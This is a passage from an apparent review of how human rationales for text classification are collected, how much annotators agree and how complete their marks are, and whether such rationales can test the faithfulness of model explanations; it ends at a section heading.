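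The two results are compatible. Pasting in one passage is much less work than marking evidence throughout a review, and Sullivan's participants did only ten reviews, so they had little time to get faster. McDonnell and colleagues also paid the same five cents for either version of the task, so slow workers had less reason to keep going until their twentieth excerpt. Rationales may well add little work when one good passage is enough. An exhaustive rationale requires annotators to keep looking after they have made up their minds, and practice is unlikely to eliminate that extra work.

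### Choosing the annotators

Before comparing instructions, Chiang and Lee tried to find out how selective they had to be in recruiting workers. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates (the percentage of a worker's past tasks that employers accepted) above 80%, 90% and 95%. They expected each text to take about 40 seconds.

About 17% of the CoS-E annotations from workers rated above 80% had no marked words, compared with about 1.7% from those rated above 95%, although Chiang and Lee said in the instructions that they would reject such annotations. Time spent was a less reliable guide to quality. On SST-2, workers rated above 80% averaged 71 seconds per text, more than twice as long as the better-rated groups, but about a third of them spent less than 30 seconds and about a third spent more than 90.

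A high approval rate didn't guarantee good annotations either. In all three groups, Chiang and Lee found people who marked only the first word, missed obviously important words, or marked stop words and punctuation apparently at random. Some workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, which is meant to identify consistently good workers, did the same.

For the main experiment, Chiang and Lee therefore recruited workers with approval rates above 95% and more than 5,000 accepted tasks, gave them ten trial texts, and chose those who took a reasonable time and consistently produced sensible marks. This selection was probably necessary, but it was partly circular. Although Chiang and Lee tried to be open-minded about different styles of marking, someone had to decide what counted as a sensible mark before the experiment could measure how people mark.

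Asking for a rationale can discourage careless work. McDonnell and colleagues did not screen their workers. Individual workers judged a page's relevance correctly 65% of the time when they gave only a label and 80% when they also had to paste in an excerpt, even though the researchers ignored what the excerpts contained. Their explanation is that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes as much effort as doing the task honestly.

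They also improved the combined verdict of five workers, from 92% to 96%, by keeping only judgments whose excerpts overlapped strongly with someone else's. This works well for finding reliable labels but would be a bad way to build an exhaustive rationale, because it would discard the work of anyone who found a good reason that the others had missed.

Careful annotators may also differ because of who they are. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected marks from six groups of Prolific workers, defined by two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white). On SST-2, the share of words marked ranged from 25.1% among younger Black annotators to 32.7% among younger white ones. Scored against these marks, the explanations of 16 models had an average token F1 of 0.29. The average gap between the groups a model matched best and worst was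 0.054, so recruiting a different group could change a model's score by almost a fifth.

Personal contact doesn't remove the differences either. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) personally recruited and instructed three people to mark evidence for and against claims about climate change. The annotators' average kappa was only 0.36. Many of the claims were vague. For example, the claim that the polar bear population "has been growing" gave no place or period, so even better annotators couldn't determine which evidence bears on it.

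### Why both experiments can be right

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the interface affects what people mark more than the wording of the instructions does, while Chiang and Lee conclude that different instructions produce quite different marks. They disagree mostly about what counts as a different instruction.

Most of Sullivan's wordings and Chiang and Lee's four vague ones asked in different ways for words that suggest the label, and they had no consistent effect. The large changes came from changing what people had to do. In the removal test, workers answered a question about each word instead of applying a general idea of importance. Long examples showed workers where a mark should begin and end. Without the drag tool, marking a five-word phrase took five clicks instead of one movement.

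Sullivan's participants also went through a tutorial with animated examples. If the examples were similar in every condition, they may have taught everyone to mark in much the same way, so that the wording of the instructions had little effect. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that people follow examples more closely than requests.

The number of annotators explains another apparent conflict. Chiang and Lee found poor agreement between marks made under different instructions, while Sullivan and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.95. Chiang and Lee compared individual workers, whereas Sullivan and colleagues compared groups of 18. When Sullivan and colleagues drew three people at random from each group, the average correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.65. With so few people, personal habits are easy to mistake for effects of the wording of the instructions. Most rationale datasets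 are open to this mistake because they have three or fewer annotators per text.

Removing the drag tool still changed what people marked in the larger groups. With 18 people, marks made without the tool had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with those of the group that could drag, well below the correlation between any two wordings of the instructions.

### Later evidence

Jakobsen and colleagues came closest to repeating one of these experiments. They wanted short, precise marks, so they gave Chiang and Lee's removal test to 300 Prolific workers, who marked 500 CoS-E questions between them. The workers marked 33.0% of the words, compared with 20% in the original experiment. This was also a larger share than in either of the study's two sentiment datasets.

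In Jakobsen's study, by contrast, workers chose their own answers, the questions came from a harder set, and nobody had selected the workers for sensible marking. The instructions also included a worked example, with four of the nine words (44%) marked in the question "Where do you find the most amount of leafs?" Since long examples made Chiang and Lee's workers mark more, this one may have undone some of the effect of the removal test. Whatever the cause, precise wording does not always produce short marks.

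For SST-2, Jakobsen and colleagues asked for "all the words" that showed evidence for the label, and workers marked 29.6% of the words. That is at the bottom of the range Chiang and Lee got from their vague wordings, none of which asked for everything. Having to click on each word may have lowered the number. Still, this is a second study in which asking for "all" produced no obvious increase.

*LiTEx* (2025) has evidence that the task can affect highlights more than the choice of annotator does. Two annotators read 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with its label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. The original e-SNLI annotators had highlighted essential words first and then written an explanation from them. The two new annotators' highlights had an average intersection over union of 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with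 the original highlights. *LiTEx* attributes the gap to subjectivity in choosing words, but if that were the main cause, the new annotators should have differed from each other about as much as from the original ones.

Dragging may also have led annotators to highlight too much in a different task, described in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023). Annotators explained how one sentence bears on another, then used a tool that allowed dragging to highlight the words that mattered most for the explanation. Many highlights covered whole clauses, and on average the explanations mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the tool caused this, though they had no comparison group without dragging. They also attribute better agreement between Sullivan's annotators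 to the removal of dragging, but in Sullivan's data agreement clearly improved only when the instructions were also changed to ask for "words".

A newer way of collecting rationales leaves people with little to mark. In *Learning to Explain*, two people checked rationales that a language model had proposed. For SST-2 these averaged three words, and the checkers' agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. The paper attributes this agreement to clear words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but Sullivan's participants also read reviews full of clear words and agreed far less. People who start from the same proposal would naturally tend to end up with similar marks. If the model leaves out a reason, both checkers have to notice the omission for themselves.

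The amount marked can change even without new annotation. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) followed Carton's method of deriving rationales from the phrase ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their rationales cover 46% of the words, compared with 34.6% in Carton's version and 21% under Chiang and Lee's removal test. All three figures are for sentences from the same collection of film reviews.

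### What the experiments do not separate

Removing the drag tool could have led people to mark fewer words in two ways. Sullivan and colleagues expected that clicking each word would make people more careful, in which case the missing words were ones they hadn't meant to include. Or clicking may have been tedious, so people skipped words they considered relevant. Participants without the drag tool finished faster, which fits the second explanation better, though they also had fewer words to mark. A researcher could test this by showing people their finished marks and asking whether anything was missing.

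The effect of asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" is also uncertain, because Sullivan and colleagues tested it only with annotators who could not drag to select text. Annotators who can drag might ignore the distinction.

Chiang and Lee compared workers with different approval rates under only one instruction. They reported how long each group took and how often it marked nothing, but not how much it marked. Careless workers might benefit more from a precise instruction than careful ones, or they might ignore it. Chiang and Lee also did not report how many workers passed their screening or how many texts each one marked. If a few people marked most of the texts under one instruction, the average for that instruction would partly reflect their habits.

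All of Chiang and Lee's workers received the label and all of Sullivan's participants chose it, so neither experiment shows how much choosing the label matters. Brandl and Eberle compared language models' explanations with two sets of rationales for SST-2 sentences, one from Jakobsen's crowdworkers, who had chosen their own labels, and one from two trained linguists, who had received theirs. The explanations mostly reached a similar, moderate level of agreement with both sets. But the sentences and the annotators' training also differed, and Brandl and Eberle counted a word in the crowdworkers' rationale only if enough of them had marked it, which removes much of the individual variation.

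Nobody in either experiment had a full list of the evidence in each text, so the results show what makes people mark more or fewer words, but not whether the extra words express additional reasons.

A better experiment would use short texts in which the researchers had placed a known number of separate reasons. Some annotators would only be told to mark "ALL" the reasons, others would also see examples with every reason marked, and others would have to reread the text before finishing. The researchers could then count how many reasons each group missed, regardless of how much surrounding text the annotators had marked.

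## Disagreement between annotators and tests of completeness

The third premise in the case for gold rationales is that another competent annotator would mark the same words if asked fairly. Even people who agree about the label often mark different words. When Sullivan and colleagues had people label film reviews and mark the evidence, Krippendorff's alpha was close to 1 for the labels but only about 0.3 for the rationales, even among people with the same instructions and marking tool.

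An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what random marking would produce. Suppose everyone marks 12% of the words, which was typical in this experiment. If one person has marked a word, an alpha of 0.3 means another person has a 38% chance of marking it too (0.12 + 0.3 × 0.88), compared with 12% if both marked at random.

Nearly everyone marked the same few words in each review, but participants differed over indirect remarks, negation and complicated sentences. For example, one reviewer wrote "you'll be glad I didn't say too much", and about half of the participants in the first phase marked "glad". The remark suggests the film is worth seeing unspoiled but doesn't directly praise anything.

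Sullivan and colleagues conclude that such low agreement casts doubt on using rationales as ground truth. This is a serious problem for marks from one or two people, but larger groups are much more consistent. If the marks of two individuals correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the averages of two groups of k people will correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.3, this gives 0.56 for groups of three and 0.89 for groups of 18. The experiment's actual correlations at these sizes were slightly higher. The share of people who mark a word is therefore fairly stable, even though individuals disagree. To reach a correlation of 0.9, a researcher would need about 21 annotators per text.

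Annotators sometimes agree more on rationales than on labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement on both for two datasets of social media posts. In HateXplain, three annotators classified each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, with an alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales. People who disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive may still point to the same slur. In HateBRXplain, two experts judged whether comments about Brazilian politicians were offensive, and alpha was higher for labels (0.75) than for rationales (0.62).

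### How many passages other people also marked

Zaidan and colleagues compared annotations by four people, two paid students and two of the researchers. Each pair gave the same label to 92% to 97% of the film reviews. For the rationales, the researchers counted a passage as shared if it overlapped at all with one of the other person's passages, so "great" would match "I think this is a great movie".

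| Annotator | Passages per review | Also marked by student A | By student B | By researcher C | By researcher D | By at least one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 5.02 | – | 69.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Student B | 10.14 | 42.3% | – | 50.2% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
| Researcher C | 6.52 | 49.0% | 68.0% | – | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| Researcher D | 11.36 | 39.7% | 56.2% | 49.3% | – | 75.5% |

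Student A marked the fewest passages, and someone else also marked nearly all of them. Researcher D marked the most, including about 2.8 passages per review that nobody else marked. Those passages could be good reasons the others missed or weak ones they would have rejected.

Differences in thoroughness don't explain all the disagreement. Student B marked twice as many passages as student A, yet 30% of student A's passages overlapped with none of student B's.

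Overlap can also hide disagreement. Researcher D mislabelled some positive reviews as negative, and four passages that researcher C had marked as positive evidence overlapped with passages D had marked as negative evidence. One contained the words "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The researchers agreed that the passage mattered but drew opposite conclusions from it.

### Agreement with a majority that includes the annotator

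DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.85 for six of the datasets in ERASER, which are much higher than an alpha of 0.3. But for three of these datasets, they compared each annotator with the majority vote on each word, which raises the kappa because the majority included that annotator's own vote.

Comparing annotators with their own majority can give a higher kappa than comparing them with each other. Suppose two people each mark 20 words of a 100-word review and have 10 of those words in common. They agree on 80 words, the 10 that both marked and the 70 that neither did. Chance agreement is 68%, so their kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.38. The "majority" of two people is the 10 words they both marked. Each person agrees with this majority on 90 words, and chance agreement is 74%, so kappa rises to 0.62. Even three people who each marked a random fifth of the words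 would have an average kappa of 0.39 with their own majority, although any two of them would have a kappa of about zero.

The datasets affected are the film reviews (0.71), BoolQ (0.62) and e-SNLI (0.74). For the film reviews, the two readers' average recall against the majority was 0.99 and their average precision was 0.69. We would expect such high recall if the majority consisted of the words both readers had marked, because each reader would have marked all of those. The F1 score between the two readers would then be about 0.69, compared with the 0.80 reported for agreement with the majority.

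Members of the ERASER team marked a sample themselves and compared it with the existing rationales for CoS-E (0.62), MultiRC (0.73) and FEVER (0.85). These figures do not have the same problem, but the samples were small, with only 24 documents for FEVER. In FEVER and MultiRC, annotators choose whole sentences, so they can't disagree about where a passage starts or ends.

### Mistakes, stopping points and different views

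Two annotators can mark different words for three reasons. One may have made a mistake, such as marking "I expected to hate it" as negative evidence and overlooking "but I was wrong" in the next sentence. One may have stopped sooner, after finding enough evidence to justify the label. Or they may disagree about what counts as evidence. For example, one may think "the cinema was half empty" suggests a bad film, while the other thinks it is irrelevant to the film's quality.

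These causes have different remedies. Training and checking can reduce mistakes, and clearer instructions or better pay can persuade annotators to keep looking. Annotators may still hold different views after careful discussion, and then there is no single set of marks that every competent annotator would produce.

An agreement score doesn't distinguish between the three, but a researcher can do so by showing annotators the passages that others marked and asking whether those passages support the label. An annotator who stopped early will accept them, while one with a different view will reject them. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset that applies this kind of check to written explanations, with 7,732 judgments of whether 1,933 explanations are valid, or four per explanation.

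Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend reporting both how much annotators agree and how plausible people find their explanations. If agreement is low but people find most of the explanations plausible, the task probably has several correct explanations.

### Combining three people's marks

When several people mark the same text, researchers usually combine their marks into one rationale. They can keep the words that everyone marked (the intersection), that most marked (the majority), or that at least one person marked (the union).

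Take a negative review that contains the sentence "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat, and I left early to catch a train". The exhaustive rationale is "plot drags" and "jokes fall flat". Leaving early is not evidence against the film, because the reviewer had a train to catch. Three annotators mark:

- Ana: "jokes fall flat"
- Ben: "plot drags" and "fall flat"
- Chloe: "jokes fall flat" and "I left early"

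| Rule | Resulting rationale | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | "fall flat" | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Majority | "jokes fall flat" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Union | "plot drags", "jokes fall flat", "I left early" | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The union of the annotators' marks is the best starting point for an exhaustive rationale, because it is the only rule that keeps Ben's point that the plot drags. It also keeps Chloe's mistake, so someone has to check the passages that only one person marked. Without this check, adding annotators would make the union worse, since every careless mark would stay in.

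A majority vote is a poor way to build an exhaustive rationale because it removes reasons that are easy to miss. If three annotators each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a subtle reason, at least one will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will only 22% of the time and all three only 3% of the time. The intersection, which keeps only the reasons all three marked, is more suitable when a researcher wants a few undisputed hints, though it will be empty if each annotator chose a different good reason.

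Users of a dataset often can't choose between these rules. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the creators of several datasets, including WikiAttack and ERASER's second round of annotations for film reviews and BoolQ, collected more than one explanation per text but released only one. If the released film-review rationales contain only the words that both annotators marked, even these "exhaustive" rationales omit every reason that only one annotator found.

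### Differences between groups of annotators

The choice of annotators may also affect which words are marked as the rationale. Jakobsen and colleagues compared the marks from their six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, using only texts where all six annotators had chosen the same label. This left 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 film-review sentences and 161 of 500 CoS-E questions.

The groups' marks still differed. White annotators' marks were, on average, the most similar to everyone else's. Younger Black annotators' marks were the least similar, except on CoS-E. On the two sentiment datasets, the 16 models' explanations generally matched older annotators' marks better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except among white annotators on the film reviews.

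However, only one person from each group marked each text, so the study cannot show whether two people from different groups disagree more than two people from the same group do. Some of the differences may also be due to how much people marked. On the film reviews, younger Black annotators marked the least and younger white annotators the most. If both groups marked at random, their expected F1 scores with someone who marked an average amount would be about 0.27 and 0.31, so the group that marked less would appear to agree less. The results are a good reason to recruit varied annotators and report their demographics, but they are weaker evidence that each group justifies labels in its own way.

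People can choose the same answer for different reasons without any of them being wrong. In CoS-E, the answer to "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?" is a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues note that one person might choose it because of "people standing", another because of "a line outside", and a third because of both.

### Different reasons for the same label

Written explanations make it easier to see when annotators choose the same label for different reasons. Hong and colleagues studied two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, in which annotators judged how one sentence relates to another and explained their choice. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds, including those based on word meanings, on something the first sentence does not mention, and on background knowledge.

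When four people all chose the same label, two of their explanations were of the same kind 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% of the time in LiveNLI. When the four were split among three labels, the figures were 50% and 54%. In LiveNLI, people who all agreed on the label were only slightly more likely to give the same kind of reason.

These figures are only a rough guide to how often people's reasons match. The sorting was imperfect, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.79 between two people who sorted the same explanations. Two explanations of the same kind can also rely on completely different words.

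When annotators give different reasons for the right label, some of those reasons can also be bad. In one LiveNLI example, the first sentence describes an author's hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and what would be evidence for or against them. The second states that the hunches were unrealistic. Three of the four annotators called this a contradiction. One of them argued that the author had given evidence for the hunches, so they were probably realistic. Another wrote that the text did not state that the hunches were unrealistic, which supports the label "neutral" better than "contradiction".

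Individual habits explain some of the variation. One annotator in LiveNLI relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%, although all three explained largely the same sentence pairs. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also looks for stable habits in VariErr and describes its annotators as "not interchangeable", even in how they use labels. Consistent habits do not cancel out in a large dataset as random slips tend to, which matters most when each person writes a lot of the explanations. In e-SNLI, the average worker wrote 860, according to Wiegreffe and Marasović.

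A person's reason can also change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the explanations the same people gave for their labels when the premise was a sentence and when it was an image. Among 850 pairs of explanations from cases where the pattern of disagreement had changed, annotators kept the label and gave a similar reason in 234, and kept the label but changed the reason in 157. These changes in reason do not mean that people are unreliable, because an image contains different evidence from a sentence, but the labels alone would not reveal them.

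Highlights can also miss differences in annotators' reasons. *LiTEx* gives an example in which two annotators highlighted the same words but explained the label differently, and another in which annotators highlighted different words but gave the same explanation. High agreement between highlights is therefore only indirect evidence that annotators had the same reasons.

### Why agreement does not show completeness

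Annotators can agree perfectly and still miss most of the evidence. If a review gives five reasons to avoid a film and every annotator marks only the first, alpha is 1 and recall is 20%. This could easily happen in FEVER, where annotators were instructed to select only the first of several equally relevant entries. Two people who followed that instruction would agree and leave the rest unmarked. FEVER has the highest kappa in ERASER, even though its ordinary annotators found only 72% of the evidence that expert annotators did.

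Researchers can also raise agreement through training. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a collection of hateful and harmless posts, annotators initially agreed 61% to 80% of the time. Agreement rose after the researchers held more guidance sessions and had them annotate the data again. The second round probably removed some mistakes, but training can also raise agreement by teaching everyone to ignore the same kind of evidence, such as sarcasm.

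To find out whether marks are complete, a researcher has to look for evidence that the annotators missed.

### Asking a second reader to look for missed evidence

The most direct test is to give a new reader the marked text and plenty of time, and ask for every reason the marks leave out. Thorne and colleagues did something similar with FEVER's expert annotators. All but nine of the ordinary annotators found more than 70% of the evidence the experts found, so the omissions were not due to a few careless people. The researchers accept that guaranteeing complete evidence is "not feasible".

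A completeness test works better if the second annotator marks the text before seeing the first annotator's marks, because it then also shows how much of the first annotator's evidence the second would have missed. Someone else can then judge the passages that only one of them marked. If the second annotator missed several good reasons, a third will probably find reasons that both missed.

A small sample can reveal a serious problem but can't prove that a dataset is complete. If careful readers find nothing missing in 50 randomly chosen texts, up to 6% of the texts in the dataset could still have missing evidence, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to check about 300 texts and find no missing evidence.

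### Asking new readers to label what is left

Another test is to delete the marked words and ask people who haven't seen the original text to predict the label from what remains. If they can, the annotators left evidence unmarked. In the example with three annotators, deleting the majority's rationale leaves "The plot drags, the, and I left early to catch a train". Most readers would still call this negative, so the majority's rationale isn't exhaustive. Deleting the exhaustive rationale leaves nothing that suggests what the reviewer thought of the film.

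The readers need the option of answering "can't tell", and the researcher needs to know how often they would be right by guessing. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, guesses will be right about half the time, and the chance of guessing at least 60 of 100 correctly is about 3%.

When a negative review also contains praise, deleting all the criticism may leave only the praise, so readers will confidently call the review positive. Their confidence doesn't mean that the annotators missed any criticism. The researcher should therefore count how often readers recover the original label, rather than how often they feel sure of an answer.

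The gaps can also reveal the label. A reader who sees "I want my ___ back" can easily guess the missing word. Deleting the whole sentence prevents this, but may also delete evidence that the annotator failed to mark. Readers may also be unable to predict the label when weak evidence remains, so this test is better at finding serious omissions than at proving a rationale exhaustive.

### Estimating the total from two people's overlap

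Researchers can also estimate how much evidence two annotators both missed, without having to find it. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a pond. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch more. If 40% of the second catch have tags, they estimate that they tagged 40% of all the fish.

The marks that Zaidan and colleagues collected can illustrate the method, although they did not use it. Student B marked 10.14 passages per review, and these overlapped with 69.6% of student A's. If student A's passages are typical of all the evidence, student B found 69.6% of it, which implies a total of 10.14 / 0.696, or 14.6 passages per review. If student B's passages are treated as typical instead, student A, who marked 5.02 per review, found 42.3% of the evidence, which implies a total of 5.02 / 0.423, or 11.9. The two estimates differ because one long passage can overlap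 with several short ones.

A rough estimate is therefore 12 to 15 passages per review, of which student A marked 34% to 42%. The second set of readers whom DeYoung and colleagues hired to mark everything averaged 11.8 passages per review, but they read different reviews and marked longer passages.

The estimate of 12 to 15 is probably too low. The method assumes that every passage is equally easy to find, but both students are likely to notice "don't go see this movie" and both may miss a sarcastic aside. Suppose a review has 10 obvious reasons that everyone marks and 10 subtle ones that each person has a 20% chance of marking. Two people would each mark 12 on average and have 10.4 in common, which gives an estimate of 12 × 12 / 10.4, or 13.8, instead of 20. If each found half of the subtle reasons, the estimate would be 18.

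The other pairs of annotators follow this pattern. The estimated total is about 10 passages per review for student A and researcher C, who marked the least, and 17 to 18 for student B and researcher D, who marked the most. However, thorough annotators may also mark more passages that aren't evidence, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. A researcher who uses this method should therefore first remove any passage that other people don't accept as a reason, and shouldn't count two passages as a match just because they share some text.

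### Rationales that a language model drafts

In some recent work, a language model writes the rationales and people check them. *Learning to Explain* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark words in SST-2 and in CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Its main text describes the test sets as independently annotated by two people, but according to its appendix, the two people only verified the model's rationales, with alphas of 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA. They seem to have checked fewer than half of the test examples.

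High agreement between two people who check the same drafts is no evidence that the drafts are complete. If both accept every draft unchanged, alpha will be 1 no matter how many reasons the model missed.

When the researcher compared the model's draft marks on SST-2 with human marks during development, the drafts had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77. They missed 23% of the words that people marked, and 42% of the words they included were ones that people had not marked. Checkers can correct both kinds of error, but rejecting a highlighted word is easier than noticing a missing one. On CoLA the drafts were much better, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.92, perhaps because a grammatical mistake is often confined to a few words. Newer models may produce better drafts.

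Later users may not realise how the rationales were made. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on 50 examples from each of three datasets and called the rationales "human-annotated". Their appendix describes the same drafting and verification process for SST-2 and CoLA, with the same alphas. Someone who read only the main text would think people had marked the words from scratch.

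Both papers also list an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain's rationales, but this figure appears to measure agreement on labels. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models, gives it while describing how three annotators voted on each post's label. Comparing it with agreement on verified rationales is therefore misleading and makes the verified drafts look unusually reliable.

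Drafts may still be useful as training data. *Learning to Explain* trained a small program to predict important words using the drafts for SST-2 and CoLA, then tested it on HateXplain, where people had marked the words themselves. Its F1 score was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 other methods, so the drafts evidently contained information about what people mark. But marks that are good enough for training may be too incomplete to serve as a gold standard.

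Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having people edit explanations as well as accept or reject them, which lets them add missing reasons. A researcher could test whether they do by secretly removing a good reason from some of the model's drafts and counting how often the checkers put it back. If they restore only half of the deleted reasons, they are probably also missing many of the reasons that the model overlooked.

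It is safer to have people mark the text first and then ask a language model for anything they missed. Other people can judge its suggestions without knowing whether a person or a model made them. The model then helps with the part people are most likely to skip, and its omissions do no harm because people have already marked the text themselves.

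## Can human rationales show what a model relied on?

The fourth premise in the case for gold rationales is that a model can fairly be held to the annotators' marks. Researchers need a strong version of this premise if they treat agreement with people as evidence that an explanation is faithful. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. People marked certain words as the reasons for the label.
2. The model relied on the same words.
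3. A faithful explanation of the model's prediction would therefore pick those words.
4. This explanation picks them, so it is probably faithful.

Collecting rationales provides no evidence for step 2, because no model is involved. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) rejects the step, arguing that neural networks do not make decisions as humans do. It cites a model that could still make its prediction without the question on a large share of examples from RACE, a large reading-comprehension dataset. People usually need the question. A faithful explanation of this model might give the question little weight, and would then score badly against human rationales.

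### What a match or a mismatch can mean

The earlier review reads, "This is Mara Lind's third film. The script is brilliant. The acting is superb." A model labels it positive, and an explanation method reports which words the model relied on.

| The model relies on | The explanation picks | The annotator marked | Result | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces of praise | Both pieces of praise | Both pieces of praise | Match | Nothing |
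| The director's name | Both pieces of praise | Both pieces of praise | Match | The model and the explanation method |
| The director's name | The director's name | Both pieces of praise | Mismatch | The model |
| Both pieces of praise | The director's name | Both pieces of praise | Mismatch | The explanation method |
| The praise for the acting | The praise for the acting | The praise for the script | Mismatch | The human rationale |

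An agreement score separates matches from mismatches but doesn't show where the fault lies. The match in the second row is the most dangerous result, because a bad model appears to have good reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with heatmaps over images. The model and the explanation method can each be right or wrong, and someone who judges by whether the heatmap looks sensible reaches a correct conclusion in only one of the four combinations.

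A match with human rationales is still some evidence of faithfulness. *Logic Traps* accepts that if a method picks the same words as human annotators without having used their annotations, the similarity may well come from the model. But a program that looked up words in a list of praise and criticism would also match many human rationales, without examining the model at all.

A method's design can also produce agreement with human rationales. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for the parts of a text that a model treats as evidence for a class, and add a term that favours continuous passages over scattered words. They argue that explanations should include context, since a reader who sees only "good" cannot rule out that the text said "not good". The argument is reasonable, but the added term would bring explanations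 closer to the passages people mark even where the neighbouring words had no effect on the prediction.

If agreement with people reliably indicated faithfulness, methods that agreed better with people should also score better when researchers delete the words each method chose and measure the effect on the model. DeYoung and colleagues published both scores. The table compares LIME with attention, the weights that a model gives to words when it combines them. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, and higher is better for both scores.

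| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random order | Comprehensiveness score: attention | Comprehensiveness score: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

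LIME has the higher comprehensiveness score on all five datasets, but attention matches the human rationales better on three of them. On CoS-E, LIME matches them less well than a random ordering of the words does. The comparison somewhat favours LIME, because both LIME and the comprehensiveness score measure how the prediction changes when words are removed. Even so, a researcher who chose between the two methods only by how well they matched human rationales would often choose the one that picked out words that mattered less to the model.

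### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping human judgment out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot supply the correct explanations in advance.

In their example, a judge sees a prediction that an offender will commit another crime, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome. The explanation could cite the offender's previous convictions when the model had relied on something the judge would never accept.

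Jacovi and Goldberg also want the correct labels kept out of the evaluation, since a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Human rationales justify the correct label, so they don't show why a model chose a wrong one. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) point out in *QUACKIE* that if a benchmark includes wrong predictions, a more accurate model will therefore seem to have better explanations, but that if it leaves them out, researchers with different models will be scoring their methods on different examples.

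Measuring whether explanations help people perform a task does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had done.

However, they don't think explanations need to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies what a model does, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

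### Testing human rationales on models

Carton and colleagues reversed the usual comparison by testing how well human rationales served as explanations of a model's predictions.

The researchers trained four types of model on each of six datasets: film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), WikiAttack, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. Two of the models were logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other two were neural networks, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. The researchers slightly changed the two deletion scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so that both run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

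The human rationales often scored poorly. When the researchers deleted them, RoBERTa's probability for its original prediction fell by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, and the simpler models' probabilities fell much less. Sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest on five of the six datasets, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model.

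The scores did not show which datasets had exhaustive marks. With RoBERTa, the film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness score, even though their marks are incomplete.

Four of Carton and colleagues' examples show how a rationale can get a bad or misleading score:

| Text | Problem | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: the claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997 | The rationale leaves out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
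| WikiAttack: a comment with two attacks | The annotator marked only one | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| e-SNLI: a man "sits" on a couch, then is "laying" on it | The model has not learned that the two words conflict | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| WikiAttack: "makes sense . have a good one ." | The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text | 0.971 | 0.0 |

Carton and colleagues attribute the first two failures to the annotators and the others to the measurements. In the couch example, any reader would see the contradiction from the two marked words. The model used those words too, since deleting them undid its prediction, but they were not enough for it on their own. The annotator gave a good reason for the label but an incomplete account of what the model needed.

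The last comment contains no attack, so its annotator correctly marked nothing. This empty rationale still scored 0.971 for sufficiency, because the model would have predicted "no attack" whatever the annotator had marked.

### Correcting for a model's default prediction

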